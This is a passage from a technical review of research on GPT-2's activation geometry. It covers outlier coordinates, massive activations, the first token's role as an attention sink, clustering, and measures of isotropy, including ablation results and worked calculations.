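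*VISIT* (2023) identifies a few MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium as one source of such additions. These neurons are highly active on many different prompts, and each has three exceptionally large output weights, so they write large values into a few coordinates whenever they are active. The paper compares their effect to a constant bias added to the residual stream.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of extreme value that earlier authors often treated together. A massive activation is a single number in a single token's vector, with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median, while an outlier feature is a coordinate that is large for many tokens. In two LLaMA-2 models, the massive activations and the outlier features were in entirely different coordinates. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the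 first token.

For GPT-2 the two kinds seem to overlap. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 medium has outliers in the same coordinates at all token positions and for every input, with the most extreme values at the first position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identified three coordinates in GPT-2 small with massive activations at the first position. These may be the three that dominate the cosine, but the only evidence is that both sets contain three coordinates. Comparing the coordinate numbers would settle it. A separate question is why the extremes fall on individual coordinates at all. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by researchers at Anthropic, argues that this requires something in the model or its training to break a symmetry.

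Coordinates that stay dominant through the blocks may not stay dominant at the output. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight newer models and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical magnitude was among the top 1 percent of all values in its layer. Most of the outlier coordinates in the last layer were not outliers in earlier layers. The eight models did not include GPT-2, but the abrupt change in its shares between layers 11 and 12 would fit this pattern.

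### Does GPT-2 depend on these coordinates?

A coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity but have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by ablation, setting one coordinate at a time to zero and running the rest of the model. They did this for every coordinate in each of the last four layers and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text.

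In GPT-2's final layer, zeroing the coordinates that contribute most to the cosine similarity changed the predictions only slightly. Conjecture's post appears to contradict this, saying that GPT-2's outliers have a "large differential impact on the loss" (the model's average prediction error) when zeroed. The post gives no number, layer, method or source for this claim, and its authors did not release their code.

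There is a simple way for a large coordinate to have no effect at the output. GPT-2 computes a score for every token t in its vocabulary as

score(t) = Σᵢ xᵢ Wₜᵢ

where x is the activation at layer 12 and Wₜᵢ is coordinate i of the token's unembedding vector. Zeroing coordinate i subtracts xᵢWₜᵢ from the score of each token. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If xᵢ is 100 and Wₜᵢ is 0.3 for every token, all 50,257 scores drop by 30 and no probability changes. The coordinate matters only to the extent that Wₜᵢ differs between tokens. Anyone with GPT-2's weights could check how far this accounts for the result.

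Every later attention and MLP layer reads the coordinate, so changing it inside the network can affect the model's predictions. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) tested this in GPT-2 large by setting to zero the weights and biases with which the MLPs write to a chosen coordinate, in all blocks at once. Disabling the single most damaging coordinate raised the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six coordinates together raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, more than 300-fold. That corresponds to a loss of at least 8.7, compared with 10.8 for a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens.

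Kovaleva and colleagues selected GPT-2's six coordinates by how much damage disabling them caused, not by their size, so they may not be the ones that dominate the cosine. Their experiments on BERT-base compare layers more cleanly because the method and the two coordinates stay the same. Disabling both coordinates throughout the model raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs raised it only to 2.31. Disabling the two coordinates in just the first or just the last layer did little, but the damage grew as the intervention extended backwards from the last layer. In BERT, then, the damage depends on how many layers lose the coordinates, not only on how close the intervention is to the output.

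Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, zeroed GPT-2's massive activations only at the early layer where they first appear, and perplexity on WikiText went from 30.22 to 30.21. The same intervention on LLaMA-2-7B raised it from 5 to more than 8,000. The intervention changed very few numbers in either model; in GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. GPT-2 may be resilient because it can rebuild the missing values. Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that its later MLPs transform the position embeddings in much the same way as the first one, only more weakly.

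Attention in GPT-2 small uses the three massive coordinates, even though removing them does not harm perplexity. Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the three columns that read these coordinates in the model's key projections, which help determine how much attention each token receives. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367, while zeroing three random columns had no measurable effect. They did not report how zeroing the three columns affected the loss.

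The table sets the interventions on GPT-2 side by side.

| Study | Model | What is set to zero | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timkey and van Schijndel | GPT-2 small | One coordinate, all tokens | Final layer | Predictions barely change |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 large | One coordinate of the MLP outputs | All blocks | Loss from 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Six coordinates of the MLP outputs | All blocks | Perplexity up over 300-fold |
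| Owen and colleagues | GPT-2 | Massive activations at the first token | Layer where they first appear | Perplexity from 30.22 to 30.21 |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three columns of the key projections | Attention layers | First-token attention from 0.563 to 0.367 |

The layer explains only part of the conflict between Timkey and van Schijndel's result and Conjecture's statement, because zeroing outliers in the last layer does hurt some models. In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, pythia-12b's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0 to 34.3 percent when they zeroed its 36 last-layer outliers. These coordinates mostly push predictions towards frequent words such as "the". The exceptions were opt-13b and gemma-9b, which lost less than half a percentage point and had the fewest outliers, four and six respectively. GPT-2 resembles these two models in having few dominant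 coordinates, about three, but Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed only one at a time.

The effect of removing a coordinate also depends on whether it is removed before or after LayerNorm rescales the vector. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its learned gain and bias in LayerNorm to zero. These are applied after LayerNorm has divided the vector by its standard deviation, so the other 767 coordinates keep their values. Deleting a coordinate from the residual stream is more disruptive. At layer 11, the top three coordinates contribute 0.52 to the average cosine and so hold at least 52 percent of a typical vector's squared length. Without them the vector would be about 31 percent shorter, and the next LayerNorm would enlarge the remaining coordinates by a factor of about 1.4.

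The gain-and-bias method is even weaker in the layers before the last. GPT-2's LayerNorms act on copies of the residual stream, so zeroing one gain and one bias removes the coordinate from the input to a single attention or MLP layer, but later blocks still receive it. Timkey and van Schijndel's ablations of layers 9 to 11 are therefore hard to compare with Kovaleva and colleagues' intervention in every block.

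Conjecture suggested that the outliers might act as a bias, or be spare coordinates where the model writes values it does not need. A reader of the forum version of *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* objected that zeroing unneeded values should not increase the loss much. But if those values are large enough to set the scale of the other coordinates, zeroing them changes the rescaling and could increase the loss even if they carry no information about the text.

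Replacing a coordinate with its mean is a better test of that, because it removes the variation between tokens and leaves the scale nearly intact. Sun and colleagues tried this on the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B. Setting them to zero ruined the model's performance, while setting them to their mean changed almost nothing. In GPT-2, Owen and colleagues found both replacements harmless, but only for the massive activations and only at one layer. Conjecture's claim is therefore plausible when several coordinates are removed throughout the network, but unsupported for a single coordinate at the output. A decisive experiment would replace the three coordinates that dominate the cosine similarity in GPT-2 small with zero and then with their means, at each layer in turn, and report the loss each time.

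## The first token, clusters, and what remains after the mean is subtracted

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* that GPT-2 small's activations form two separate clusters rather than all lying in a single cone. When they subtracted each cluster's mean from the activations in it, the average cosine similarity fell to nearly zero at every layer.

Cai and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to three dimensions and look for clusters. They measured cosines between different words in the same input and, separately, between occurrences of the same word in different inputs. Before centring, the similarity between different words was high, and early layers appeared more isotropic than later ones. They concluded that isotropy exists in these models, but within the clusters.

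Part of this result is arithmetic, since centring any group of activations with similar lengths brings its average cosine similarity close to zero. The more informative finding is that GPT-2's activations had to be centred with two cluster means instead of one overall mean, which raises the question of which tokens are in the smaller cluster.

### How long the activations at position 0 are

The first token of each input is the obvious candidate. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine similarity between pairs of first-position activations is above 0.99.

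First-position activations are also extremely long. In *the curious case of the bos token*, a 2025 blog post, Dial plotted GPT-2 small's residual stream for a short prompt that began with a special start-of-text token. At position 0, coordinate 447 reached about 3,000, while values at later positions were typically about a hundred times smaller. LayerNorm divided the first token's vector by its standard deviation, roughly 100. Over 768 coordinates, that implies a length of about 100 × √768, or 2,800, which agrees with the value of about 3,000 at coordinate 447.

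The earlier formula relating the average cosine to the common mean vector gives typical lengths for ordinary tokens. The table below applies it to Adler and colleagues' centroid lengths and Timkey and van Schijndel's averages, assuming a first-position length of 3,000 at all three layers.

| Layer | Length of an ordinary activation | Distance from the ordinary mean | Length at position 0 relative to an ordinary activation |
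|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65 | 43 | 47 times |
| 8 | 99 | 72 | 30 times |
| 10 | 140 | 99 | 21 times |

These are estimates, because the two studies used different texts and Adler and colleagues averaged over word types. The estimates are accurate enough to show the scale of the difference.

In the ICLR Blogposts article, GPT-2's activations at position 0 are very long in the middle layers but not at the beginning or end. These lengths are averages over every token in the vocabulary, each given to the model alone. Activations at other positions, measured in passages from old books, lengthen gradually across the layers and never become as long. The model is named as GPT-2 large, but the blocks are numbered from 0 to 11, which fits only GPT-2 small, so the model's size is uncertain.

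Timkey and van Schijndel's distance experiment helps show where the change occurs in GPT-2 small. After they removed the three coordinates with the highest variance, the remaining ones explained 78 percent of the variance in distances at layer 2, but only 26 percent at layer 3. A few extreme vectors that appear at about layer 3 would produce this pattern. Dial traced the growth of coordinate 447 to the MLP in "layer 2". If the post counts layers from zero, as it does when numbering attention heads, this is the third block, whose output is layer 3 in the numbering used here.

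At layer 11 the figure jumps back to 97 percent. The first token's activation may have become much shorter by then, or its extreme values may have spread to a fourth coordinate. The published values are consistent with either explanation.

The first token also stands out in the larger models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 models, the coordinates of the first token and of any end-of-text token consistently have a higher variance than those of other tokens.

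### Whether first tokens make up the small cluster

A clustering method that minimises squared distances, such as k-means, would almost certainly separate activations this extreme from the rest. Suppose a share p of the sample comes from position 0, where all activations are the same vector, at a distance D from the mean of the ordinary ones. Let s be the root-mean-square distance of ordinary activations from their own mean. The total variance is then

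(1 − p) s² + p (1 − p) D²

The second term disappears when the two groups get separate means, so the split removes a fraction

p D² / (p D² + s²)

of the variance. At layer 8, with D = 3,000 and s = 72, that is 93 percent for inputs of 128 tokens and 63 percent for inputs of 1,024. One token in a thousand is enough to account for most of the variance.

By the same numbers, subtracting a single mean can fail. With ten-token inputs, a tenth of the activations come from position 0, and they pull the overall mean about 300 away from the ordinary tokens. Subtracting this mean leaves the ordinary activations with a shared offset of 300, four times their typical spread, and an average cosine of about 0.94 between them. The average over all pairs, including those with first tokens, is still about 0.60. It falls to about 0.09 with 128-token inputs and is close to zero with 1,024. Whether each cluster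 needs its own correction therefore depends on the length of the texts.

This makes it very likely that first tokens form most or all of the small cluster from about layer 3 to layer 10. The explanation is weaker at either end of the network, where first-token activations are not exceptionally long. End-of-text tokens could also belong to the cluster if the sample contains them. Counting the cluster's members is an easy check, because a cluster made only of first tokens must have exactly one member per input.

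Other clusters have a different origin. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, ran k-means on activations from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa and found that most clusters contained punctuation, such as full stops and commas. Timkey and van Schijndel's plots suggest something similar, since the distribution of the highest-variance coordinate often has two peaks, one of which belongs to a particular position or type of token.

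### The link to attention sinks

The first token's unusual activation is closely tied to its role as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads that operate independently. For every token, a head distributes weights over that token and the ones before it. These weights must add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. A common hypothesis is that when a head finds little useful information in the other tokens, its leftover attention goes to the first one. Dial's measurements fit this hypothesis. In the intermediate layers, the value vector at position 0, which is what a head copies from that token, is much shorter than at other positions, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

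Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small creates its sink. A head scores how much token i should attend to token j by multiplying a query computed from i with a key computed from j:

score = (xᵢ W_q + b_q) · (xⱼ W_k + b_k)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' normalised activations, W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and b_q and b_k are learned biases. One of the four terms in the expanded product, b_q · (xⱼ W_k), depends only on token j, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In most of the deeper layers, this term is far larger for position 0 than for any other position.

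The reason lies in the first block, where the MLP transforms the first position embedding into a vector whose values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The b_q term also gives these coordinates unusually large weights. To test this explanation, the researchers changed one part of the model at a time and ran it on 300 inputs of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They recorded the average attention that tokens in the second half of each input gave to position 0.

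| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position embedding with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the first two positions' MLP-processed position signals | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position embeddings | 0.557 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |

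If these tokens attended equally to themselves and all earlier tokens, position 0 would receive about 0.034 of their attention. By that standard, replacing the position embedding or swapping the processed signals removes the sink completely, while erasing the token has no real effect. This also explains the cosines above 0.99, because position 0 has the same position embedding in every input, and that embedding largely determines the activation.

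The two accounts differ on where the large values arise. Ran-Milo and colleagues emphasise the first MLP and describe later MLPs as having a similar but weaker effect. Dial found the main increase in coordinate 447 two blocks later, if the post's numbering starts from zero. The two findings are compatible if the first MLP sets the direction and a later one amplifies it, but neither study tests this.

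Once the activation is long, later blocks can hardly change its direction. An output of length 100 at right angles to a vector of length 3,000 turns it by less than two degrees. Two first-position activations of that length keep a cosine above 0.99 as long as the parts in which they differ are each shorter than about 300. Every ordinary activation in the table above is shorter than that.

The sink does not require this length, however, because LayerNorm rescales each activation before attention uses it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* makes the same point about newer models, whose normalisation also leaves only the activation's direction for later layers to use. In a GPT-2 experiment that supports this point, Dial trained the model with a learned vector that replaced the first token's activation after each block. The values at position 0 stayed between −3 and 3, but the token still attracted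 substantial attention.

It is still unclear why ordinary training produces such a large value. When Dial continued training OpenAI's GPT-2 small with a fresh optimiser, the largest value fell from 3,000 to 1,000. Dial therefore suspected that the optimiser's momentum had helped to make the value so large.

Newer models reach a similar state in other ways. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that they form a sink at position 0 within two blocks, even without a special start token. According to *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), some also turn ordinary tokens into sinks partway through the network. In one 14-billion-parameter model, such tokens behaved normally until layer 22 and then closely matched the first token. These secondary sinks were absent or very weak in small base models, so GPT-2 small is less likely to have many of them.

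### Why a zero average cosine is not an even spread

Rajaee and Pilehvar repeated the cluster-by-cluster centring and reached the opposite conclusion from Cai and colleagues. BERT and RoBERTa became much more isotropic, but GPT-2 did not. Their plot of GPT-2's activations after centring shows points spread along a line. Points arranged this way can have an average cosine of zero, as in the earlier example with an artificial coordinate of +50 or −50.

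The disagreement comes from the measure. Rajaee and Pilehvar used a partition score, which sums an exponential over all activations w for a given direction u:

F(u) = Σ exp(u · w)

The score is the smallest value of F divided by the largest, over the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the matrix of activations. It is close to 1 if the activations are spread evenly. GPT-2's score was initially 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Subtracting one overall mean lowered it to 2 × 10⁻²²⁰. The best result, with nine clusters, was only 1 × 10⁻⁴¹. With 20 clusters, BERT scored 0.26 and RoBERTa 0.60.

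These tiny numbers exaggerate the contrast because the exponential makes the score extremely sensitive to the activations' length. If one activation out of 10,000 extends 104 units along one direction, the score is about 10⁻⁴¹, even if the rest are spread evenly near the origin. Dividing every activation in this example by 100 would raise the score to almost 1 without changing any angles. The plotted line is therefore better evidence of unevenness in GPT-2 than the score.

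Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that neither average cosine similarity nor the partition score measures isotropy. They define a set of vectors as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, regardless of its mean. Subtracting the mean can bring the average cosine similarity to zero without changing the variance in any direction. The means can be large. *IsoScore* reports values between −32 and 198 in the mean vector for GPT-2 on WikiText-2.

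Their alternative, IsoScore, compares the variances along the principal components. Let λ₁ to λₙ be these variances for activations with n coordinates. The published procedure rescales the list of variances to length √n, measures its distance from a list of ones, and converts that distance to a score between 0 and 1. The algebra simplifies to

k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

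The number k is an effective count of directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, k is 1 and the score is 0. If the variance is equal in all n directions, k is n and the score is 1. With two directions whose variances are 3 and 1, k is 16/10, or 1.6.

Rudman and colleagues tested four models (GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT), and every layer scored below 0.18. In a space of 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 equally used directions (k). GPT-2 scored far lower. Rudman and colleagues state that its activations do not use even one dimension evenly, which by their definition means a score below 1/768 and therefore a k below 2. The first principal component alone must then hold more than half of the variance, because the largest share of variance is always at least 1/k.

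First tokens could produce such a low score in the middle layers, but probably not in the last one, where their vectors are no longer exceptionally long. The likely cause there is the dominant coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel report that these coordinates have exceptionally high variance in GPT-2's final layer, and that one to three of them still determine the differences between cosines after the mean is subtracted.

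Rudman and colleagues also dispute the claim that later layers are less isotropic, since IsoScore did not fall significantly with depth. Their argument about average cosines is less convincing. They obtained lower averages than earlier studies and attributed the difference to sampling noise, because those studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1, and the standard error from 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03 in any number of dimensions. A large gap must come from something else, such as the choice of text or tokens.

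Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy is incompatible with clusters. Two compact clusters that lie far apart create a large variance along the line between them, which limits how evenly the variance of the whole set can be spread across directions. Subtracting each cluster's mean removes this variance from the researcher's copy of the activations, but not from the activations GPT-2 uses. Cai and colleagues' finding therefore applies to the shape of the space within each cluster, while IsoScore measures the isotropy of the whole set.

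### A peak in the middle layers

Measured by variance, anisotropy also follows a different course through the network. In *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023), the researchers collected activations from Wikipedia text in batches of at least 4,096, centred them, and computed the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of each batch. Their measure is

anisotropy = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

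The first principal component's share of the variance is 1 if all the centred activations lie on one line, and 1/768 if they spread evenly over 768 directions.

In the models that predict the next token, including GPT-2, the measure formed a bell-shaped curve across layers, peaking in the middle. In models such as BERT, it was more even. The average cosine similarity of GPT-2 small is lowest in the middle layers, at around layer 8, so the two measures follow nearly opposite patterns across its layers.

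This peak could also come from one very long activation per text, which is the likely reason for Bihani and Rayz's similar result. The lengths above allow a check. The variance that separates first tokens from the others lies along a single direction, so its fraction of the total, pD²/(pD² + s²), is a minimum for the first component's share. The following percentages are calculated from the lengths above, not measured, and assume that the first token stays 3,000 away from the ordinary mean at all three layers.

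| Layer | Minimum share, inputs of 128 tokens | Minimum share, inputs of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 82% |
| 8 | 93% | 63% |
| 10 | 88% | 47% |

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the last column gives the largest distance the first token would need, as long as the sample includes the first token of every input. At layer 8, the first token's activation would have to be about 2,300 away from the others to account for half the variance in 1,024-token inputs, and about 800 away in 128-token inputs.

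The effect nearly vanishes outside the middle layers. At layer 1, ordinary activations have a typical spread of about 27. If the first token were 100 away from their mean, it would account for only about 1 percent of the variance in 1,024-token inputs. The final LayerNorm gives every token the same standard deviation before it applies the learned gain, so the first token can't dominate through its norm alone. The calculated curve therefore rises sharply in the early blocks, declines through the middle, and is low at the end. It has the right overall shape, though it is more lopsided than a bell.

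The calculation shows that first tokens are enough to produce a peak in GPT-2 small, but not that they produced the published one. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not specify which size of GPT-2 they used, how long their inputs were, or whether they kept the first tokens. Ordinary activations may also become more concentrated in the middle layers. Measuring anisotropy without position 0 would show how much of the peak remains.

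Results from training provide some indirect support. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the measure rose during training and then levelled off in two other models, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B. When Dial trained GPT-2 from scratch, the extreme values at position 0 also developed gradually, over roughly the first 10 billion tokens.

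## What attention and MLP outputs add to the residual stream

The attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in the same GPT-2 block can have different average cosine similarities. The stream is a running total, so it can be either more or less anisotropic than any of its parts.

Let e be the mean of the summed token and position embeddings, and let aₖ and mₖ be the mean attention and MLP outputs of block k. After block n, the common mean vector of the stream is

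μ = e + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ + mₙ

To divide μ among the components, take each component's mean c and compute its projection on the total:

share of c = (c · μ) / ‖μ‖²

The shares add up to 100 percent because the components' means add up to μ. A component whose mean is at right angles to μ has a share of zero, and one whose mean is more than 90 degrees from μ has a negative share. Suppose an attention layer has a mean output of +10 along some direction, an MLP has −6 along the same direction, and everything else adds +1. Then μ has length 5, and the shares are 200, −120 and 20 percent. Both outputs could be highly anisotropic when measured separately, even though their means partly cancel in the residual stream.

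A share applies to only one depth because μ changes with every block. It describes only the common mean vector, not the spread of activations around it.

### Which blocks supply the mean in GPT-2 small

The centroid lengths from Adler and colleagues limit how much each block can contribute to the final centroid, but they do not separate attention from MLPs. If μₖ is the centroid after block k and μ is the centroid after block 12, the embeddings and first k blocks together contribute a share of μₖ · μ / ‖μ‖², which cannot exceed ‖μₖ‖ / ‖μ‖. The centroid's length is 166 after block 11 and 379 after block 12, so the embeddings and first eleven blocks contribute at most 44 percent and the last block at least 56 percent. The last two blocks contribute at least 74 percent, the last three at least about 80 percent, and the embeddings less than 1 percent.

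In the middle of the network, more of the mean comes from earlier components. At layer 8, the embeddings and the first block together contribute at most 52 percent of it, and blocks 2 to 8 contribute the rest. These limits are for averages over word types, so the split could differ somewhat for the mean over running text.

Cancellation can't be inferred from the lengths, because a block that adds 5 to the centroid's length could have done so without any cancellation, or its attention could have added 30 and its MLP removed 25. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) provides direct evidence of cancellation in a newer model, a Llama model, by comparing what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. On some tokens the two additions point partly in opposite directions, most often with a cosine between −0.15 and −0.25.

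As a baseline, the researchers compared adjacent layers on different tokens and found an average cosine of −0.004. By the same argument as for a single layer, this average estimates the dot product of the two layers' mean unit vectors. The means of adjacent layers in that model therefore hardly oppose each other, and the corrections depend on the token. However, the average covers layers 4 to 20, so positive and negative pairs could cancel out. It would also be small if each layer's mean were short. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-2.

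### How averaging makes attention outputs similar

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it can attend to. Averaging preserves what these vectors have in common and reduces what is particular to each.

Suppose each value vector is the sum of a shared mean with squared length 1 and an independent variation with average squared length 9. Two such vectors have an expected dot product of 1 and an average squared length of 10, so their cosine is about 0.1. If we average nine of these vectors, and separately average nine others, the shared mean still has squared length 1, but the average squared length of the variation falls to 9/9 = 1. The cosine between the two averages is therefore about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

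With unequal attention weights p₁, p₂ and so on, the cosine between two separate averages is

1 / (1 + 9 Σ pᵢ²)

A head that puts all its weight on one token stays at 0.1, while one that puts half its weight on one token and divides the rest equally among eight others reaches 0.28.

Tokens in the same text often attend to the same earlier tokens, which raises the similarity further. If two of the nine-vector averages share five vectors, their expected dot product rises from 1 to 1.56 and their cosine to 0.78. Attention outputs from one text should therefore be more similar than outputs from different texts, even if the value vectors are not.

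The example depends on the value vectors having a shared mean. *Exclusive Self Attention* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Across 1,024 training sequences, value vectors from the same head and sequence had a positive cosine similarity on average. Because each comparison was within one sequence, part of the similarity may come from the text's topic rather than a mean shared by all text. The attention weights on the token itself were also relatively large, and the head's output resembled the token's own value vector. A large weight on one token limits the effect of averaging, as in the case where one token has half the weight.

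The sum of nine vectors from the example has the same direction as their average, and cosine depends only on direction, so two such sums also have a cosine of 0.5. The residual stream is also a sum. If GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP outputs each had an average cosine of 0.1, shared the same mean, and varied independently, their total would have an average cosine of 24/(24 + 9), or 0.73. If the 24 means were instead at right angles to one another, the total's average cosine would still be 0.1. The anisotropy of the residual stream therefore depends on the directions of the components' means as well as on the anisotropy of each component.

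### Biases and the first token

Attention can add a shared direction even when the value vectors have no common mean. Each value vector includes a learned bias b, and since the attention weights add up to 1,

Σ pᵢ (vᵢ + b) = Σ pᵢ vᵢ + b

The value bias comes through unchanged whichever tokens the head attends to. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, used this to merge the value biases of GPT-2 small into the bias of the attention output. They also folded in the preceding LayerNorm's learned gain and bias. Each attention layer then has a single constant vector that it adds to the stream at every token. In the averaging example, a constant of squared length 1 at right angles to the shared mean would raise the cosine from 0.5 to 0.67.

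Knittel and colleagues found that this constant was much larger in the last attention layer of GPT-2 small than in the others. They tentatively suggest that the model uses it to reduce the relative weight of the original token embedding before the prediction. A large constant in the last layer is consistent with the centroid lengths, which require the twelfth block's mean output to be at least 213 long. They do not report the constant's length, so the attention bias could account for most of that output or only a small part.

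Knittel and colleagues also report that the mean of GPT-2's embeddings and intermediate activations is near zero, below 0.05. This appears to be a mean over one token's coordinates, because they use it to argue that LayerNorm's centring distorts angles very little. Such a mean is compatible with the long common mean vector in the residual stream, since it can be near zero even when all activations share a few large positive and negative coordinates.

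MLPs can add a shared vector through their output bias and their nonlinear function, although they process each token separately and so do not average across tokens. GPT-2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and sets large negative ones to nearly zero. If a neuron's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its outputs have a mean of 0.28 and a mean square of 0.43. With random output weights and no bias, the outputs of an MLP built from such neurons would have an average cosine of about 0.28² / 0.43, or 0.19. An output bias could cancel this shared vector or enlarge it. Trained neurons do not receive standard normal inputs, so this calculation shows only that an MLP can produce anisotropy even when its input has none.

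Attention to the first token is another possible source of similarity between attention outputs, because the value vector at position 0 is nearly the same in every input. Its effect depends on that vector's length. Suppose a token gives 56 percent of its attention to position 0, about the share that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured, and divides the rest equally among nine ordinary tokens. If the first token's value vector were as long as the others and at right angles to their mean, the cosine between two outputs would be 0.95. If it were a tenth as long, the cosine would be 0.54, hardly more than without it. Dial found that this vector is much shorter in the intermediate layers, so the attention sink is probably not the source of most of the similarity there.

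### Published cosines for each component

In *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, Jorgensen (2023) measured the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in all four sizes of GPT-2, using text from an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. At each layer, Jorgensen averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of activations, separately for each kind. The thesis plots the results as curves and describes them as follows.

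| Activation | Average cosine similarity in all four models |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Above zero at every layer, with an increase in the last few |
| Attention output | Above zero at every layer, but lower than in the stream |
| MLP output | Some similarity in the penultimate layer |

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* includes a later version of the measurement, again plotted as curves, from 44 strings of fewer than 1,000 characters. With 44 strings of similar length, about 2 percent of pairs come from the same string, so similarity within a text could raise the average by at most about 0.02.

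The three curves are in the order one would expect from the arithmetic. Attention averages over tokens and MLPs do not, which could explain why similarity appears in all the attention layers but is noticeable in few of the MLPs. The residual stream's higher values suggest that the mean outputs of different layers at least partly reinforce one another. They could also come from a few layers with very long mean outputs, which stay in the stream after they are added. Near the end of GPT-2 small, the centroid lengths support the second explanation, since the last block contributes more than half of the mean.

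At least one output of the first block must also be strongly anisotropic. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings are so short that the activations at layer 1 are almost entirely the sum of one attention output and one MLP output. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.626 for these activations. If both outputs had an average cosine of ρ and varied independently, the average for their sum could be at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). To reach 0.626, ρ has to be at least 0.46, so at least one of the two outputs must have an average that high, unless their variations partly cancel.

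This calculation does not show whether the attention output or the MLP output is responsible. Jorgensen's description suggests attention, because Jorgensen mentions MLP similarity only in the penultimate layer. But Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first MLP writes very large values at position 0, and it may write smaller versions of them at other positions.

Evidence from GPT-2 XL, the largest model, also points to the blocks rather than the embeddings. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a forum post published a month before the thesis, plots the average cosine in the model's residual stream for ten sequences. The average was small at first and increased greatly after the first layer, so the post concludes that the embeddings alone do not produce the large mean.

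### Separate regions for attention and MLP outputs

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo studied the same outputs with a different method in a November 2025 article, later published by ICLR Blogposts. In their plots, attention and MLP outputs from the intermediate blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMA lie in clearly separate regions.

The GPT-2 measurements used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. Each attention and MLP output was recorded before it was added to the residual stream. The intermediate blocks are numbers 2 to 8, counting from 0. The size of the GPT-2 model is uncertain, as it is for the measurements of length. The measurements exclude position 0, whose long activations would obscure the rest.

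Ning and colleagues then reduced the outputs to two dimensions in two ways. First, they fitted a principal component analysis to all the individual outputs, without subtracting the mean, but plotted only the average output of each layer at each position over the 128 passages. The separation appeared both with the outputs' original lengths and after they had scaled every output to length 1. Second, they used UMAP, which arranges points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close in two dimensions. They fitted it to a random 100,000 individual outputs, using cosine distance, and plotted a different 500,000.

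The plots are good evidence that a layer's type affects the direction of its output. Length cannot explain the separation, because the separation remains after scaling and also appears with a distance that ignores length. Attention outputs from seven blocks occupy one region, which also suggests that their means have something in common. When means have something in common, they add up in the residual stream.

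Averaging outputs over passages removes most of the information needed to estimate their average cosine similarity. For example, the mean attention output and the mean MLP output could both have length 1 and be at right angles. If individual outputs vary around these means with an average squared deviation of 1, the average cosine between outputs of the same kind is 0.5. If the squared deviation is 99, the average cosine is 0.01. But averaging over 128 passages shrinks a squared deviation of 99, spread evenly over 768 dimensions, to a standard deviation of about 0.03 along each axis of the plot, so both cases would appear as two tight, well-separated groups.

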